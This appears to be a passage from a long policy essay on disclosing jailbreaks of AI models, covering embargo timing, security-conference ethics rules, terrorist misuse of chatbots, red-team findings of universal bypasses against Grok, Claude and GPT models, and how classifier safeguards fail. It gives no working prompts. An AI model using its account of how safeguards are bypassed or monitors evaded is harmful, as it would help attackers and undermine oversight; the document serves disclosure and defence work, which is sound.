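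The case for immediate publication depends heavily on the fix taking only 7 days. If the repair takes 60 days whether or not the method is public, publishing at once leads to 600 misuses rather than 60. Public pressure can make a developer start work sooner or put more people on the problem, but it can't make a technically difficult repair easy. A researcher who says publication will force a fix should therefore have some reason to think the developer is neglecting the problem and could solve it quickly.

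The case for an embargo depends just as much on attackers not having the bypass yet. If they already misuse it eight times a day, the private route is better only when that route takes less than nine days (70 ÷ 8 = 8.75). An embargo achieves very little for a trivial rewording that thousands of people have probably tried.

The example also treats every misuse as equally serious and leaves out the people who would stop relying on the safeguard if they knew about the bypass. The researcher can partly help them by announcing that the bypass exists, as Calif did with the iPhone. But if the bypass depends on wording, even a short announcement may reveal too much.

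### When no fix is coming

For an open-weight model, the same calculation never gives a date for publication, because no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. With the figures above, attackers would misuse the bypass once a day without publication and ten times a day with it. Waiting 60 days would avoid 540 misuses, and each further day would avoid another nine. With no fix to wait for, the researcher has to decide whether to publish and how much to reveal.

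Hardware researchers sometimes face the same decision. According to TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* (2026), a team called Paradigm Shift published an attack in June 2026 on a flaw that no software update can repair, in the permanent startup code of certain iPhone chips. Publication at least helps the owners of affected phones, who are the likely victims and can buy a newer model, but someone at risk from another person's misuse of an open-weight AI model can't protect themselves by replacing anything.

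A private report about an open-weight model can still be useful. The developer may be able to make its next release more resistant, and companies that run the current model as a service can add their own classifiers. These are reasons for a short delay with a definite purpose. If the bypass also works on closed models, their developers need time as well, and the embargo should depend on how long they need.

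Publishing a bypass for an open-weight model may do little harm, since attackers can remove the model's refusals anyway. This is a better argument for publication than the hope that it will lead to a fix, but it has to be true of the particular model and harm.

### What the security conferences require

Leading security conferences require researchers to address disclosure before their paper appears, but the rules for 2026 differ considerably. USENIX, the computing association that runs the USENIX Security Symposium, gives the most detailed guidance. IEEE, the engineering body that runs the Symposium on Security and Privacy, sets a clear deadline for telling the company concerned. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* refers authors to USENIX's ethics policy for details. NDSS makes the ethics section optional but still expects authors to address possible harm.

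| Conference in 2026 | Ethics section | Harm and mitigation | Disclosure to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Compulsory | Authors list mitigated and unmitigated harms and explain their decision to publish. | Before submission, unless the authors make a convincing ethical case for a delay |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | Compulsory, though it may just read "None" | Authors should avoid needless harm to users and protect them where possible. | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
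| CCS | Compulsory for papers that raise ethical concerns | Authors weigh risks against benefits and describe how they reduced harm. | An example of how authors can reduce harm, with details left to USENIX's policy |
| NDSS | Optional | Authors must address possible harm from both the research and its publication. | For a potentially high-impact vulnerability, a report or at least a plan for one |

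All four can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and NDSS says it may do so regardless of scientific merit. IEEE doesn't accept papers conditionally, so its reviewers can't approve one on the understanding that its authors will contact the company later, but they can reject it for the missing report.

None of the four requires a bypass paper to include a defence. Happe and Cito read USENIX's rules as asking authors to list their mitigations or, if they offer none, the remaining risks. A team could therefore publish a bypass that nobody knows how to fix, provided it had told the developer, listed those risks and justified its decision. This is close to what supporters of openness want, except that the team also has to report privately and explain itself.

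USENIX wants early reports because adversaries may discover a vulnerability independently, so a researcher's silence can leave people exposed. The company may also need a long time to develop a fix. USENIX requires authors to state whom they told and what happened. If a flaw is widespread, it suggests they may do better to involve a coordinating organisation, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

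USENIX doesn't let authors justify a decision just by pointing out that earlier papers did the same. This rule is particularly relevant to bypasses because the unreported ones in Happe and Cito's audit followed early precedents. Most of the audited papers appeared before the 2026 rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work.

The disclosure rules may not cover every bypass. IEEE's rule applies to "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems to include a bypass of a commercial chatbot. USENIX mentions jailbreaks among the attacks that authors may study, but its disclosure rule refers only to vulnerabilities. A reviewer would probably apply that rule to a paper whose main result is a bypass, but perhaps not to one that used a bypass only to get an experiment running. The conferences could settle this by adding a sentence that says which bypasses their rules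 cover.

### Time to fix, and access to the code

None of the four sets a minimum delay between telling a company and the public, but peer review often creates one. For the first round of USENIX Security 2026, researchers had to submit by 26 August 2025 and hand in final versions by 15 January 2026, after which USENIX put the papers online. A developer who heard about a bypass just before submission would have had about 20 weeks. Researchers with an accepted paper could ask USENIX to hold it back until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, which would have given the developer almost a year.

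Authors can also skip that delay by posting a preprint, an unreviewed version of their paper, on a site such as arXiv. USENIX allows authors to do this during review and to disclose vulnerabilities to companies or the public. IEEE also permits preprints but asks authors not to advertise their results widely, and NDSS discourages preprints but doesn't forbid them. A team can therefore tell the developer on Monday, submit on Tuesday and put the full method online on Wednesday without missing a disclosure deadline. Reviewers might later object that the team had done too little to reduce harm, but the method would already be public.

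Open science rules create another difficulty. In 2026 USENIX expected authors to share their code and data at submission, and made acceptance conditional on keeping them publicly available. It allowed exceptions, for example to prevent misuse of an attack before defences were in place, but authors had to explain them. ACM CCS has a similar exception and encourages authors to provide partial or redacted material. The default is still to release ready-to-use code, so only teams that withhold a bypass as a precaution have to explain their decision.

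For its 2027 conference, USENIX asks authors to share their materials with reviewers where possible, even if the materials will never be public. Reviewers can then check that a bypass works while the instructions for it stay private. This partly answers the complaint that withholding materials prevents verification, although reviewers are few, busy and unlikely to repeat a large experiment.

USENIX's 2027 call for papers no longer requires the ethics appendix. USENIX still strongly encourages authors to write one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds, but it expects most established kinds of research to need little analysis. The change may save many authors from writing boilerplate. It also relies on them to recognise when their work carries an unusual risk, which many of the audited teams apparently failed to do.

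IEEE has taken a somewhat different approach for 2027, requiring authors to fill in an ethics field when they register a paper. Papers that develop new modes of attack should also discuss in detail whether and how somebody could use them for harm. IEEE's deadline for telling the company hasn't changed, and neither have NDSS's ethics rules.

### Papers outside the security conferences

A large share of bypass research probably never comes under these rules. NDSS may reject papers whose main contribution is to AI rather than security, and USENIX requires work on AI to be relevant to people who study the security of whole systems. ACM CCS excludes collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes". Rando would presumably approve of these exclusions, but researchers can still submit the excluded papers to AI conferences or leave them online as preprints.

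Bypass research is also published outside the four security conferences. *JailbreakRadar*, for example, appeared at ACL. AI conferences have their own traditions, such as the broader-impact statement, and Happe and Cito mention earlier audits of these statements in papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. But an author can write thoroughly about a paper's possible effects on society without contacting the developer.

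Conferences can enforce their rules only by rejecting papers. Rejection is a serious penalty for a doctoral student who needs publications, but it has almost no effect on a hobbyist who posts bypasses on social media. Outside academia, coordinated disclosure depends on personal judgment and on whether the developer offers a workable way to report.

### A bypass withheld in July 2026

The pseudonymous hacker Pliny the Liberator is known for releasing bypasses openly. According to SecurityWeek, he claimed in June 2026 to have "liberated" Claude Fable 5. In July he reportedly said he was withholding what he claimed was a universal bypass for a disclosure period.

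If he meant a period with an end date, he was accepting a delay but not permanent secrecy, which is roughly what security researchers agreed to decades ago. That would be notable for someone with his reputation, since no conference could reject him and his audience expects him to publish. By then the US government had also restricted a model over a reported bypass, so a new public claim could have affected many people besides the developer.

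One person's announcement is weak evidence of a wider change, and outsiders can't test a claimed bypass while its finder keeps it private. Delaying publication protects people only if the finder gives the developer the details and the developer uses the time to work on a fix.

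## Whether publication helps people who mean harm

An embargo is justified only if attackers would otherwise use what researchers publish, and the case for withholding working instructions altogether depends on that assumption even more. The assumption is plausible, but it isn't proved by the fact that papers describe bypasses and criminals misuse chatbots. Proof would require evidence that attackers used a published technique, that they couldn't easily have managed without it, and that the chatbot's answers helped them meaningfully more than the tools they already had.

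The last two conditions can greatly reduce an alarming number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer finds 1,000 cases in which attackers got a harmful answer by using a technique from a paper. In 900 of them, the attacker would have succeeded anyway, perhaps by lying about their purpose or switching to a less protected model. In another 80, the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine. Publication made a difference in the remaining 20. Those cases could still be terrible, since even one might involve a pathogen, but the developer can learn very little about them from the total of 1,000.

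Developers can best check the first condition because they have records of what users typed. If a distinctive wording never appeared before a paper came out but appeared hundreds of times the following week, people were almost certainly copying the paper, though many of them might be curious readers or other researchers. To check the second condition, a developer could see whether the same accounts had already got harmful answers in other ways. To check the third, it could try the same requests on weaker models.

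These checks would miss a lot. A search for the published wording won't find an attacker who has rewritten it, and somebody who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record with the developer. A lack of documented cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### What former Boko Haram members described

As part of its case for better disclosure, AI Frontiers cites Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria that reportedly trains its members to get past AI refusals. The claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools. They described using AI to identify captured military hardware, troubleshoot weapons,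 help design explosive devices and review attacks afterwards.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the group's leaders set up dedicated teams and allowed only trusted, trained operators to use AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that ISIS has reportedly offered training in prompt writing and jailbreaks since 2023, and has taught Boko Haram commanders to get past safety filters.

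It is much less clear that any of them used a technique from a research paper. Small Wars Journal lists jailbreaking, deceptive prompting and multiple accounts as ways they got around safeguards. "Jailbreaking" could cover anything from a made-up story to a method that took a laboratory months to develop. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, which relays an investigation by The New York Times, describes militants disguising dangerous requests as legitimate projects. Lying about why you want something is an old tactic that nobody needs a research paper to think of. The ISIS trainers may still have collected material from public sources, including papers.

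The second condition looks weaker still. A group with six chatbots from different companies can try the next one when the first refuses. Some of its questions may not have met a refusal. ASIS International describes operatives asking how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles and how to maintain stolen specialised firearms, and either could easily pass for an innocent question. According to ADF Magazine, one former member told Juelich that a chatbot would simply explain how to build a bomb when asked. But Juelich writes that users got around "some safeguards", so the models evidently blocked some requests.

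The best evidence concerns uplift. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter says in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). That benefit is believable for people who handle explosives, but these are recollections, and it is hard to know how the same fighters would have managed with a manual or an experienced bomb-maker. Juelich, who interviewed former members in 2025 and 2026, also regards Boko Haram as unusually adaptable, so it might have found other solutions to some of these problems. Because her interviewees had already left the group, their accounts don't necessarily describe current models.

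So the interviews are decent evidence that chatbots helped a terrorist group, but poor evidence that papers about bypasses did. They do undermine the idea that violent people won't bother to learn such techniques. A group with its own trainers could teach a new bypass to others. Its operators may well be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use a bypass they couldn't have invented. AI Frontiers also mentions that some former members expressed an unequivocal willingness to use chemical or biological weapons, so if a published bypass ever unlocked substantial help with those, it would have willing users.

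The same essay mentions in passing that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking, but it doesn't identify the criminals, their technique or where they learned it. At most, this shows that criminals use jailbreaks, which few people doubt.

### What attackers can do with public techniques

FAR.AI's testers found many universal bypasses for two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Their results give a better idea of what an attacker could do with material already available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, and that $24 was enough for an attack covering only hacking. The components of some successful bypasses came from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI thinks a person could find such components in about fifteen minutes.

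People who posted those building blocks evidently made the attacks easier, whether or not any criminal has used them. This is the strongest evidence that publication can help attackers, though it doesn't show how much of the material came from academic papers rather than hobbyists. It also weakens a common defence of minor bypass papers, that each adds almost nothing to what is already available. Each component may have looked harmless when somebody posted it, but the testers got their results by combining several. Nobody posting a single component would have seen the combined effect, so Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do makes sense here.

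The same finding suggests, though, that one more paper about a weak model would give attackers little help. A published recipe saves them, at most, what they would spend finding another bypass that does the same job, and that may be only $58 and some of their time. But FAR.AI's testers are specialists, and an amateur with $58 might get nowhere, so a recipe would probably help amateurs more than the price suggests.

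FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal bypass of either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. That is over 240 times the cost of finding one for Grok 4.5, so a published bypass would save an attacker far more money.

How much an attacker gains from a published recipe depends on what they want. Somebody who wants information that all four models can provide will presumably go to the cheapest, so a recipe for the best-defended model hardly helps them. A recipe for Fable 5 is most dangerous if the attacker needs something only Fable 5 can do, such as finding software flaws that other models miss.

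### How the severity scale treats publication

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, tries to turn these differences into a rating. As long as the score for capability gain ($g$) is above zero, the rater adds it to the scores for breadth ($b$), ease of weaponization ($w$) and discoverability ($d$):

$$S = g + b + w + d$$

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (None or Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A bypass that provides no capability gain stays at CJS-0.

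The score for capability gain, which concerns expertise in hacking, is easy to confuse with the score for ease of weaponization, which concerns skill with language models. A bypass gets the top capability gain score of 4 if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. The score drops if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker has to be an expert to pick out the good ones. A bypass could be easy for anyone to use and still produce nothing an experienced hacker would want.

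A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A confidential technique scores zero for discoverability ($d$), and publishing it raises that score to the maximum without changing what the model can do.

Adding publication to Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, the software flaw that every scanner now detects, shows when this matters:

| When the bypass finds Log4Shell | Capability gain | Discoverability | Rating |
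|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, with the recipe confidential | Large | Zero | Depends on the other three scores |
| December 2021, with the recipe public | Large | Full marks | The total is higher by the full discoverability score |
| Today, with the recipe confidential or public | Zero | Not needed | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in every row. In December 2021, publication would have given attackers a way to find a serious flaw that they could not have found with other tools, but today they could do this more simply with a scanner.

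Waiting can therefore sometimes reduce the danger of publication even if nobody fixes the bypass. But the score of zero applies only to finding Log4Shell. If the same technique also got a current model to find unknown flaws, a rater would have to score that separately, and might rate it as severe. A researcher who wants to publish an old bypass because its original example is harmless should check what else it gets the newest models to do.

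Because the scores are added, a famous bypass with a slight capability gain could get the same total as a confidential one with a large gain. Actual harm probably works more like multiplication, since attackers can't use a powerful technique they don't have and get nothing from a useless one. Anthropic accounts for this only when the capability gain is zero, by stopping the scoring there, and not when discoverability is zero. Giving a confidential technique zero for discoverability makes sense if only the reporter has found it, but criminals who found it first wouldn't tell anyone, so that score may sometimes be too low.

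Anthropic may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example if the bypass exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. When a paper offers no countermeasure because nobody knows of one, the lack of a fix could make the bypass more serious, whether or not it has been published.

Making capability gain the deciding factor is sensible, but it also suits Anthropic. The company first outlined the scale at the end of a dispute in which its main argument was that a bypass had produced no capability gain.

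### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

People disputed from the start how serious the Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5 was. The US government thought it serious enough to restrict a commercial AI model that the public was already using, which it had never done before. The researchers had shared their findings privately, so the episode is sometimes a misleading example in arguments about publication.

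Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts an earlier fight over military use of the company's models, after which the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In April Anthropic had given Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, to a small group of companies so they could find and patch flaws in their own software. Officials later became uneasy about how many organisations were getting access. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

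Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. It had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon's researchers found the bypass within about two days and told Anthropic. The researchers believed it let users get information that could help with a cyberattack. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

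On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Amazon shared its report with officials that night. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nellis, in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US governments crackdown*, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

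Officials say they spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., mentioned a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order to block access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

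David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version that weekend, writing that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or remove the model and that "Dario refused", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). By Sunday, 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks, which had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

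### What the two sides disagreed about

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites Politico's reporting that they were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments and felt Amazon's findings gave them proof. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

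Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen the technique find only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests, in which weaker models found the same flaws, supported this position. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. Katie Moussouris, the outside specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

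Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show what else the technique might have got out of Fable 5. A technique that has so far produced only what people could get without it might also produce things they couldn't. If officials believed the model had abilities well beyond its rivals', they could reasonably have asked whether this technique would do that.

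Anthropic responds that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability and involved only routine defensive work. The company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The centre's findings would be impressive support if it published them, but Anthropic's summary of them deserves a little caution.

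The end of the controls doesn't settle the argument either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes it to a single filter tuned to block one technique. Officials could say that Anthropic had finally fixed a serious problem, while Anthropic could say that it had got its model back by making a trivial change that made the model somewhat worse for ordinary programmers.

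On the draft severity scale, the disagreement is almost entirely about capability gain. If Anthropic is right that the gain was zero, the bypass is CJS-0, and publishing it would not have changed the rating. If officials were right that the gain was large, discoverability matters a great deal. Anthropic repeatedly described the technique as relatively simple, and a technique simple enough for anyone to find gets the highest score for discoverability even if nobody has published it. Simplicity was therefore reassuring only if the technique was also harmless, because a simple bypass that unlocked Mythos-level hacking would have been about the worst kind to leave open.

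The government's reaction can't be used to measure the danger, because officials were also responding to months of conflict and to worries about who had access to Mythos. It also isn't evidence against publication, because nothing was published. Amazon privately told the developer and then the government, and customers lost the model for more than two weeks as a result.

The case would be more serious if a group linked to China had already used the bypass, as the government suspected, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. As Nolan notes, Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, the group must have discovered the technique itself or obtained private information, since Amazon hadn't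 published it. Independent discovery would show why a researcher's silence is risky, but an unexplained suspicion from unnamed officials isn't enough to rely on.

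## Whether defenders can fix what is published

A published bypass that helps some attackers may still do more good than harm if it leads to a repair. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often leads to one. A programmer finds the faulty line and changes it, and every attack that relied on that line stops working. To fix a buffer overflow, for example, the programmer can make the program check the length of its input before copying it.

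A language model learns to refuse from examples, and what it learns has no single location among its billions of parameters, so a developer cannot fix a bypass by replacing a faulty line of code. The developer can instead train the model on more examples, train a safety classifier to recognise the technique, or tighten the policy that determines what the classifier blocks. The effects of these changes are hard to predict, and the developer can only find out by testing. A change may stop the reported prompts but miss a reworded version, or it may stop the reworded version but also block many harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

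### The cost of a stricter filter

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why filters trained on known attacks tend to lag behind new ones. Such a filter works well on requests that resemble its training examples, but attackers keep finding new forms. Developers can train it to cover more kinds of attack, but it then often refuses more harmless requests. Even a filter that wrongly blocks only 2% of harmless requests would turn away 20,000 a day on a service that receives a million of them.

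Refusal training involves a similar trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for three models that the company released in July, compares the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its predecessor on biology requests. These figures are for the models alone, without classifiers:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misuse: unsafe answers | 4.2% | 5.7% |
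| Dual use: unsafe answers | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Harmless: wrongly refused | 8.3% | 1.1% |

The newer model is much less likely to refuse a harmless question and slightly more likely to answer a dangerous one. OpenAI presumably found this acceptable because classifiers can still block the answer. The company was more restrictive about hacking. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. Those users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

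### The disagreement over how long a fix takes

According to an AI Frontiers essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to deal with bypasses, because fixing bypasses "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after a few examples, but they make the point in passing and give no figures.

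Both claims could be true, because "fix" can mean two things. Building a model that nobody can talk into giving harmful help would probably take years, while blocking one known technique may take days. Google's reason is therefore a poor one for turning reports away, since a developer that can't remove the underlying weakness can still use a report to stop people exploiting it in that way. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply depends heavily on how much a "class" includes.

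Luo and Han's comparison of 19 published attacks contains some evidence for each side. One family of attacks did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that developers can learn to block a whole family. Another family did much better. On Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 tries per request, its four attacks succeeded on 60%, 24%, 0% and 0% of requests, against 6% for plain requests. If Anthropic trained the model to resist the two that failed, that training evidently didn't carry over to the other two.

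There are other possible explanations. A model may resist a technique without any work by its developer, because it can't make sense of the altered request. Luo and Han also sorted the attacks into families by similarity, and a developer might have grouped them differently. Still, a researcher who reads that a company has blocked a type of attack should ask how many different examples the company tried.

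### How OpenAI's classifiers performed

GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards are a more recent test, and OpenAI describes both how they work and what happened when people attacked them. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety classifies the kind of risk the answer presents and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

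For the most sensitive uses, Sol has a further set of classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model while it generates an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one. A fix to one model's classifiers therefore won't automatically protect the next model.

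On deliberately difficult test conversations, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless conversations the system blocked by mistake while achieving those rates.

Missing almost a fifth of the cyber cases sounds alarming, but OpenAI argues that an attacker needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model to get substantial help with hacking. Suppose the system missed each harmful exchange independently with a probability of 19.4%. The chance that it would miss three in a row is

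$$0.194^3 \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. A universal bypass removes most of this protection, because the misses are no longer independent: a technique that gets one exchange past the system will probably get the next one past it too.

OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips to search automatically for universal bypasses, and tried the best one on a standard set of hacking tasks. With the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the bypass and 83.6% without it. Unlike many of the bypasses that Souly and colleagues studied, this one barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the bypass succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs.

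That is a good result against one attack. It supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave insofar as a developer who had the exact technique could stop it before launch, but it does not establish how the repaired system would do against a technique it had not been shown.

### The universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had already worked with OpenAI when it began ongoing tests of the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. These tests are not tied to any one launch. In several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI reported bypasses and OpenAI improved the system in response.

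AISI found universal bypasses of the cyber safeguards in every testing round up to launch. According to OpenAI, AISI's testers often developed them within hours, and the bypasses appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. Some let the model do long tasks on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Unlike real attackers, the testers could read the safety model's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. This makes the search much quicker, so "within hours" is not an estimate of how long a criminal would take. FAR.AI's team found no universal bypass of Sol when it combined simple public techniques, which suggests that the safeguards hold against attacks that take less effort.

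In each later round, AISI found another universal bypass, even though OpenAI had seen its earlier findings and changed the system. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific bypasses AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say which parts of the system it changed in response to AISI, or how often the repaired safeguards now stop the reported techniques. It does say that, before the launch on 9 July, it had mitigated all the findings from four private organisations that began testing on 3 June.

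Much the same thing had happened with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final fix.

The public account of the Sol finding is in OpenAI's system card, at the lowest level of detail. The card gives the model that failed, the domain and what the bypasses obtained, but not the general class of technique. It is a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out information that could help attackers. AISI hasn't devoted a blog post to the finding, though in February 2026 it used its blog to announce an automated technique for producing universal bypasses of the best-defended systems.

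Publishing only the existence of the Sol bypasses helped some readers. A business that was relying on Sol's cyber safeguards now knows that experts with inside access broke them repeatedly. But it did little to help other developers judge whether their own classifiers have the same weakness, unless somebody told them more in private. The tester's results also reached the public through the company it had tested, which is awkward even when, as here, the company reports something unflattering.

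### Defences built on public attacks

OpenAI repaired Sol using attacks it had found itself or received privately. Academic researchers who design defences mostly don't have that option, and two papers from 2026 show how they use published attacks instead.

Yin and colleagues propose DoubtProbe, a filter that checks a request while the model composes its answer and holds the answer back until the check is complete. One part of the filter looks directly for harmful intent. The other reduces the request to a structured summary, reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and compares the reconstruction with the original. Yin and colleagues expect a disguised request to lose something important in this process, so a mismatch is a warning sign.

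They support this with a short proof. Let $f$ be the step that turns a request $Q$ into a summary. Suppose two requests get the same summary,

$$f(Q_1) = f(Q_2)$$

but differ in some detail that matters. The reconstruction step receives identical input for both, so it can't be relied on to restore the right detail each time. The proof establishes that a detail missing from the summary stays missing. It doesn't establish that harmful requests lose more than harmless ones, which only an experiment can show.

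The experiment's results were encouraging but uneven. The filter cut the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks from 29.3% to 10.0%, and that of attacks from another public collection from 15.2% to 0.1%. It wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of the requests in a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

Yin and colleagues could still have had their main idea if they had known only the general class of these attacks. They took it from earlier studies which showed that bypasses tend to keep the harmful goal and change how the request presents it, and understanding that doesn't require a working prompt. But they couldn't have measured how well the idea worked without building their own attacks, which readers might suspect were too easy. Having two collections also helped, because a test on the second one alone would have made the filter look almost perfect.

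Luo and Han depended on published recipes even more. To find out which defences work well together, they ran five strong attacks against combinations of 15 existing defences. Some check the request, some alter it before it reaches the model, and some check the answer. Luo and Han also measured how much each defence degraded the model's ordinary answers and dropped those that did too much damage.

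The researchers found that no single defence was best, but that well-chosen combinations made the models much safer with little loss of quality. They based this on older models that are easier to break, though they report that the defences also work on newer ones. They left one well-known family of attacks out of the later tests because it no longer works on stronger models. They couldn't have learned that from a list of attack classes, though they could have used one to decide what kinds of attack to cover.

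These two papers are decent evidence that published attacks help people build and compare defences. They are weaker evidence for publishing attacks alone, because a defence team can use the prompts from an attack paper just as well if the paper also includes a countermeasure or was shown to the developer first. An embargo wouldn't have delayed either team much. The attack papers that Luo and Han cite as examples date from 2023 to 2025, so a delay of a few months would have made no difference to a study that appeared in September 2026. A defence that does well in a paper also needs much more work before it can protect a product, and neither paper describes a company adopting its defence.

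OpenAI's experience suggests that large developers have the least need for published bypasses. A company that can use 700,000 hours of computing time on its own search and invite five outside teams to attack its model will find many bypasses without reading about them. University groups and small developers don't have those resources.

### Closed models

Anthropic could update Claude Fable 5 for every user at once, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* describes the bypass behind the US restrictions as "now addressed". Reporting privately and then publishing makes most sense when one company can make such a repair. But the AISI rounds expose a weakness in the earlier calculation of when to publish, which assumed that misuse ends once the developer has installed a fix. If the fix stops the reported prompts but misses close variants, a full recipe published the next day still gives attackers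 a good starting point. A researcher could reduce this risk by trying a few variants on the repaired system before publishing, and by describing only the general class of bypass if some still work. The researcher could also ask the developer whether the fix covers the whole class, although the developer may not know.

### One technique, several developers

When a technique works on several companies' models, each company has to fix its own. The most effective attack in Luo and Han's comparison succeeded on at least 97% of requests to five of the six models they tried, and on 60% of requests to the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.

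Researchers don't always know which companies to tell about an attack. Another attack in the same study succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4o and none to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher who had tested only one of those models could easily have told the wrong companies, or told none because the attack seemed not to work.

Some repairs are also more useful to other developers than others. OpenAI's classifiers for patterns inside Sol would be useless to Anthropic, whose models have different patterns, but any developer can train its own text classifier on example prompts. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, can share such information. In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement heavily and to disclose how much they use it. A developer outside the Forum may hear about a weakness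 its models share only when somebody publishes it, which is one of the better reasons for publishing at least the class of weakness.

### Open-weight copies

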